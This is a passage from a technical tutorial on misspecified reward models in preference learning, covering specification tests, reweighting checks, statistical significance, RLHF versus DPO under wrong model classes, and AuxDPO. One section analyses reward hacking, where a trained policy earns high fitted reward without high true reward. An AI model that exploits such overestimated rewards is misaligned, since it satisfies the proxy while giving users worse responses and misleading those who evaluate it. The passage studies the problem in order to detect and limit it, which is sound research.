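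*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) applied this test to choices from larger sets. Hausman and McFadden modeled whether 1,408 households had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none, then refitted the model to only the households with a dryer. The estimated effect of operating cost almost tripled, while the effect of purchase cost stayed the same. The test statistic was 20.9, above the 1% critical value of 16.8. They emphasize that the logit structure, the choice of explanatory variables, or both could be wrong. A developer whose judges pick the best of several responses could run the same test by leaving out one response.

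How θ changes under reweighting can help distinguish these causes. The table shows the θ that fits each pair alone, for the running example and the other faults discussed so far.

| Cause of misfit | 1 against 0 | 2 against 1 | 2 against 0 | Does the fitted reward still move after adding length²? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward peaks at length 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |
| Thurstone judges, reward equal to length | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.88 | Yes, slightly |
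| The 0.6 cycle | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Half the judges ignore length, half have θ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Half want longer responses, half want shorter | 0 | 0 | 0 | It never moves |

With length² in the class, the learner can assign any rewards to the three lengths. If the estimates still change when the comparisons are weighted differently, the problem must be the link function, the pooling of judges or the assumption of a single reward. In the 0.6 cycle, for example, equal weights give all three lengths the same reward, but leaving out the comparison between lengths 2 and 0 gives rewards of 0, 0.41 and 0.81.

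Buja and colleagues point out that an estimate can stay the same under reweighting even when the class is wrong. In the running example, shifting weight between the one-step and two-step pairs leaves θ at 0. *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, a set of lecture notes, describes White's 1981 suggestion to put more weight where the squared residuals tend to be large. That doesn't help here, because every prediction is 0.5 and every squared residual is 0.25. The analyst could instead look for regions where the residuals share a sign, using separate data for the search so that the final test remains valid.

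For a neural network, the analyst should compare predicted reward differences on a fixed set of pairs rather than weights, because very different weights can produce the same reward. Refitting a large network for every bootstrap sample may take too much compute. A very flexible network may also fit every region well however the regions are weighted, which leaves little for the check to detect.

### Significance and size

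If a test is sensitive to a misfit, its statistic grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so with enough comparisons it will reject the class however small the misfit is. With the 115,396 pairs in HH-RLHF, a likelihood-ratio test of one extra feature has an 80% chance of detecting a misfit of 0.000034 nats per comparison. For preference probabilities near one half, this is a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. The misfit in the running example, in nats per comparison, is more than 2,000 times larger.

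Buja and colleagues write that misspecification is a matter of degree. An analyst should therefore report both whether the test rejected and how much a larger reward class lowers held-out log loss, with a confidence interval.

Suppose a larger class lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on 100 held-out comparisons, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.06. The result isn't significant, but the interval doesn't rule out a serious misfit. Now suppose the improvement is 0.0002 nats on a million comparisons, with an interval from 0.00016 to 0.00024. This result is highly significant, but the improvement is tiny. Both intervals measure misfit only relative to that particular larger class, which may also be misspecified.

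An improvement in nats is easier to interpret when compared with the improvement over predicting 0.5 for every pair. The two are equal for the 0.6 cycle, so its misfit of 0.020 nats is more serious than it looks. By contrast, the near-copy effect in Chatbot Arena is statistically clear but too small to change the leaderboard much.

### How misfit affects the trained policy

A small average misfit on the sampled pairs can still do serious damage, because training favors responses with high fitted rewards, including those whose rewards are overestimated. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a policy earns high fitted rewards without correspondingly high true rewards, as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

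Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and has a true reward of −1, but the fitted model gives it 4. All other responses have a true and fitted reward of 0. If pairs are drawn from the reference policy, only about 0.2% of them compare this response with another. Its true probability of winning those comparisons is 0.269, but the model predicts 0.982. This error raises the expected loss by 2.36 nats on each affected pair, but by only about 0.005 nats averaged over all pairs. Training with β = 1 raises the response's share of the output to 5%. Training with β = 0.5 raises it to 75%, and the average true reward falls from about 0 to −0.75.

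*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the fitted reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(fitted reward / penalty), so it amplifies both parts. The paper gives an example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

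Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, bound the damage. Let V(π) be a policy's average true reward minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the fitted reward, π⋆ for the policy with the highest V, and π̂ for the policy trained on r̂. If the policy class can represent the best policy for r̂, then

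V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ max over a and b of [(r(a) − r(b)) − (r̂(a) − r̂(b))].

The right side of the bound is the largest error in any reward difference. If the policy class can't represent the best policy for r̂, the bound includes an additional term for the resulting error.

The bound holds because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. Under r, π⋆ can therefore outscore π̂ by at most the average of r − r̂ under π⋆ minus its average under π̂. This gap can't exceed the largest error in a reward difference. Neither average depends on which pairs the judges saw.

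For the collector who compared only lengths 0 and 1, the largest error is 2, because the fitted reward puts length 2 one unit above length 1 when it should be one unit below. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each length equally often, the actual loss in V is 0.47. The bound is loose here, and it is hard to use because the analyst rarely knows the largest error among responses that nobody has compared.

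Shi and colleagues also show that when the reward class is misspecified, maximum likelihood doesn't generally select the reward in the class that leads to the best policy. The θ that maximizes V depends on β and the reference policy, while the maximum-likelihood θ depends on the sampled pairs. In the running example with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best θ for training is 0, but maximum likelihood on a 90/10 mix of the one-step pairs gives 0.78.

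### RLHF and DPO when a class is wrong

DPO has no separate reward model, so the kinds of misspecification that affect it differ from those that affect RLHF. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and measure performance by V.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy, RLHF may not |
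| Policy class does not | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can do better |

If the reward and policy classes are both wrong but imply the same set of rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can outperform both in this case. But if only the policy class is wrong, online DPO may still perform worse than RLHF.

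Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be inadequate than a reward class of the same size. A reward model has to score only complete responses, while a policy has to account for how each word affects the rewards of all possible continuations. This may explain why developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

The theory was tested on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. The restricted policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the restricted reward model had only its last block and head trained. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was restricted and RLHF used the true reward. It did worse when the reward model was restricted, whether or not the policy was too. These results agree with the theory, but the restricted reward model was also trained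 on a finite dataset, so estimation error may explain some of RLHF's disadvantage.

The mix of sampled pairs can determine whether DPO training raises or lowers the average true reward. In the three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the starting policy has an average reward of 1. If comparisons of the first response with the third dominate, training moves the policy's single parameter up, and a change of 0.1 lowers the average reward to 0.968. If comparisons of the first response with the second dominate, training moves the parameter down, and a change of 0.1 raises the average to 1.035. A reweighting check would reveal this change of direction.

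Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable term to each response's reward and penalizes changes in these terms that would affect the best policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gain over DPO is large, but it doesn't directly measure the harm from misspecification, because the extra terms may also help in other ways.

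### When the ranking is still right

A misspecified reward can still be good enough if it ranks the relevant responses correctly. Only the order matters when choosing the best of several responses. In training, if the policy class is unrestricted and the fitted reward ranks every response to a prompt correctly, the average true reward for that prompt can't fall. This is because training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that increases with the fitted reward, so better responses get larger factors.

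Some errors in the size of the reward are also harmless. A wrong overall scale, for example, only changes the effective β, which developers usually tune anyway. Gopalan and colleagues show that when β is large and the policy class is limited, many different rewards lead to the same policy. In their three-response example, training initially depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so even a large error in the third has no effect.

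But with a limited policy class, a correct ranking is not always enough. Suppose three equally likely responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and fitted rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. If the policy can only move probability between the middle response and an equal mixture of the other two, the mixture is better, with an average true reward of 1.5 compared with 1 for the middle response. But the mixture's average fitted reward is only 0.75, so training moves probability to the middle response.

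The ranking also has to be correct for the responses that the trained policy produces. Judges can check this directly by comparing the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's, but this can take many comparisons. In the example of the collector who sampled only length 1 against length 0, the trained policy wins 48% of these comparisons, and it would take about 4,700 of them to detect that it does worse than even. The test suggested earlier, which compares length 2 with length 1, needs only 11 judgments to find that the order is wrong.
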